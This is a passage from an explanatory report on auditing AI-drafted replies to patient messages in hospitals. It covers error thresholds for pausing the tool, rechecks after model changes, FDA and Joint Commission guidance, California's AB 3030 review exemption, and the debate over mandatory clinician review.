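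Unlike a test, an audit involves real patients. If auditors review a month's messages at once, they may discover a missed swollen calf four weeks too late. Reviewing five messages each working day covers about the same number, and someone can phone the patient while it still helps. Including some replies that clinicians wrote unaided would keep the baseline current and make it harder for auditors to guess which messages began as AI drafts.

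### When to pause

The hospital should decide before launch which results will make it stop using the drafts, because a month of bad results is easier to explain away once clinicians depend on the tool.

Some events justify a pause after a single case, such as serious harm to a patient who followed a draft's advice, or a draft that contains another patient's information. For the monthly audit, the hospital needs a limit on the number of serious errors. The table shows how two possible limits perform when auditors check 100 messages a month:

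| True share of messages with a serious error | Chance of finding 3 or more | Chance of finding 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 3% | 58% | 35% |
| 5% | 88% | 74% |

Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 1 percent. If it pauses the use of drafts at four errors, it will have a false alarm about once every four and a half years, but it will take nearly three months on average to notice that the rate has tripled. If it pauses at three, it will have a false alarm about once a year and notice the change in under two months. The lower limit seems better, since a false alarm only means that clinicians write their own replies for a while.

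The 1 percent limit is an example. A hospital could instead set the limit at the rate of serious errors in its clinicians' unaided replies, which is easier to defend to a patient. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, an audit of 100 messages is too small to show reliably whether the rate has risen, so the hospital should investigate every serious error it finds.

Other warning signs call for an investigation first. They include a sudden drop in editing, replies sent seconds after the clinician opens a long draft, and a higher miss rate when a planted-error test is repeated.

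A pause can cover one specialty or one kind of message. The model can keep writing hidden drafts while the team looks for the cause. The team should also search past messages for the same error and contact the patients who received it. One named person needs the authority to switch the drafts off without waiting for a committee.

### After a change of model or prompt

Test results apply only to the model, prompt and record fields that produced the drafts. A new model may make different errors even if it is better on average.

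After a change, the team can rerun its saved messages and compare the new drafts with the old ones. It should add recent messages, because a prompt refined on the saved set will perform better on that set than on other messages. The count of clean drafts for the rule of three restarts at zero. A new model calls for the full procedure, including the planted-error test, but a few dozen drafts may be enough after a small change to the greeting.

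A hospital may not know that its model has changed. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advise hospitals in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) to set up channels for vendors to tell them about updates that might require an extra check. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect changes to models they buy from others, and mentioned contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

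A hospital can require notice of any change to the tool in its contract, and can also check for changes itself by running the same 50 messages through the tool every week. The wording of the drafts will vary even if the tool hasn't changed, so staff should compare features such as average length and the share of drafts that tell the patient to come in.

### What US regulators and accreditors ask for

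Drafting tools don't need federal approval, according to Micky Tripathi, a former national coordinator for health IT. He said the AI feature in MyChart, Epic's widely used patient portal, isn't a medical device under the FDA's definitions (*Why MyChart's AI is unregulated*, Becker's Hospital Review).

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out when software that advises clinicians falls outside those definitions. One condition is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on them. The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for this review in urgent situations, which is another reason to withhold drafts for urgent messages. It also warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or fail to act when the software doesn't prompt them.

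That guidance gives no example of a drafted reply to a patient. The condition also concerns what the software is designed to allow, so a tool that gives the reviewer everything she needs to check a draft could meet it even if most reviewers miss most errors.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests something close to the audit described above. Clinicians could periodically review samples of a device's output after launch, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). An FDA advisory committee had already suggested periodic reviews of chat transcripts, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. But the FDA says on its page for the discussion paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which AI functions count as devices, and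 that formal policy could be months or years away.

The advice from the Joint Commission and CHAI is voluntary but applies more directly, because it covers tools for communicating with patients. The two organizations advise hospitals to test such tools locally, keep monitoring them and report safety problems. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with administration or documentation. Drafting tools belong in the first group, because a reply about a swollen calf, for example, is a clinical decision. The advice on monitoring doesn't give an error rate at which to stop using a tool, so each hospital has to choose its own.

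*Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission launched a certification in June 2026 for organisations that can demonstrate, among other things, monitoring and safety evaluation. Certification gives some information about how a hospital manages AI, but it doesn't show that a particular drafting tool has a low error rate.

Hospitals can also share what they find. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A hospital that sees an error once a year may put it down to bad luck, but reports from ten hospitals with the same tool can reveal a pattern.

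### Would a glance count as review in California?

Unlike the federal guidance, California's law on AI messages is binding, but it too relies on human review. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires AI disclosures except for messages "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider".

The act defines eight terms, including "clinic" and "artificial intelligence", but not "read" or "reviewed". It doesn't require the provider to change anything, so a draft that a doctor reads carefully and sends unedited should qualify. A draft that a nurse sends without reading plainly shouldn't qualify, but it's less clear whether a glance would be enough. The act uses both words, so a court might decide that reviewing means more than reading, such as judging whether the advice suits the patient. But the act sets no minimum time and doesn't require a record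 of the review, so a violation would be hard to prove. A check by an unlicensed assistant wouldn't qualify, however careful.

The Medical Board of California (2024) listed the exemption among recent amendments while the bill was still before the legislature. The exemption makes sense if review works, because a notice on every message that a doctor has carefully checked would tell patients little. If the doctor only glances at the draft, the patient gets neither a proper check nor a warning. Carolyn Metnick, a health lawyer, mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises organisations not to let review become a rubber stamp.

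A hospital can set a stricter standard than the act. It could write down what a reviewer must check, such as the urgency of the message and every drug and dose, and use time stamps to compare the time spent on review with the length of the draft. It could also tell patients about the AI even when the act doesn't require it.

### Should review be mandatory?

Clinicians do stop many bad drafts, as supporters of mandatory review can point out. At Stanford, the checker found far fewer errors in the drafts clinicians used than in those they discarded. In the example at the start of this section, reviewers correct 84 of the 240 serious errors in the drafts they use. If the hospital sent all 100,000 drafts automatically, and the unused drafts were no safer than the used ones, at least 2,000 messages with a serious error would go out. Review doesn't account for the whole difference, because clinicians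 ignore many drafts without reading them, but sending every draft would clearly be worse.

Review also keeps a clinician accountable for the message. A patient who receives bad advice can ask the clinician who sent it to explain, and a medical board can investigate that clinician. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) argue in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* that clinicians should have to verify what a model writes, with stricter rules for riskier uses.

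In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI-written discharge summary lists a drug that the patient's doctors had stopped. A rushed doctor skims the summary and signs it without noticing the mistake. The patient's family doctor continues the drug, and the patient ends up back in hospital. The signature makes the summary look more reliable than it is, and may make the family doctor less likely to question it.

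Critics of mandatory review worry that it gives unearned assurance. A hospital that promises a clinician will check every draft may see less need for audits, and a patient may trust a message more because her doctor's name is on it. The clinician also takes the blame for an error that most of her colleagues would have missed. These are good reasons to measure how well review works, but they don't show that patients would be safer without review.

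A more promising alternative is to drop review only for purely administrative messages, such as confirming an appointment, so that clinicians have more time for the rest. This would work only if the software could reliably tell administrative messages from clinical ones. A patient might write, "Can I move Thursday's appointment? My calf is too swollen to drive." An automatic reply that offered her next Tuesday would miss a possible blood clot, which could kill her. Review should stay mandatory for any message that mentions a symptom, a drug or a test result, and the hospital should assume that review stops only as many errors as its own tests show.
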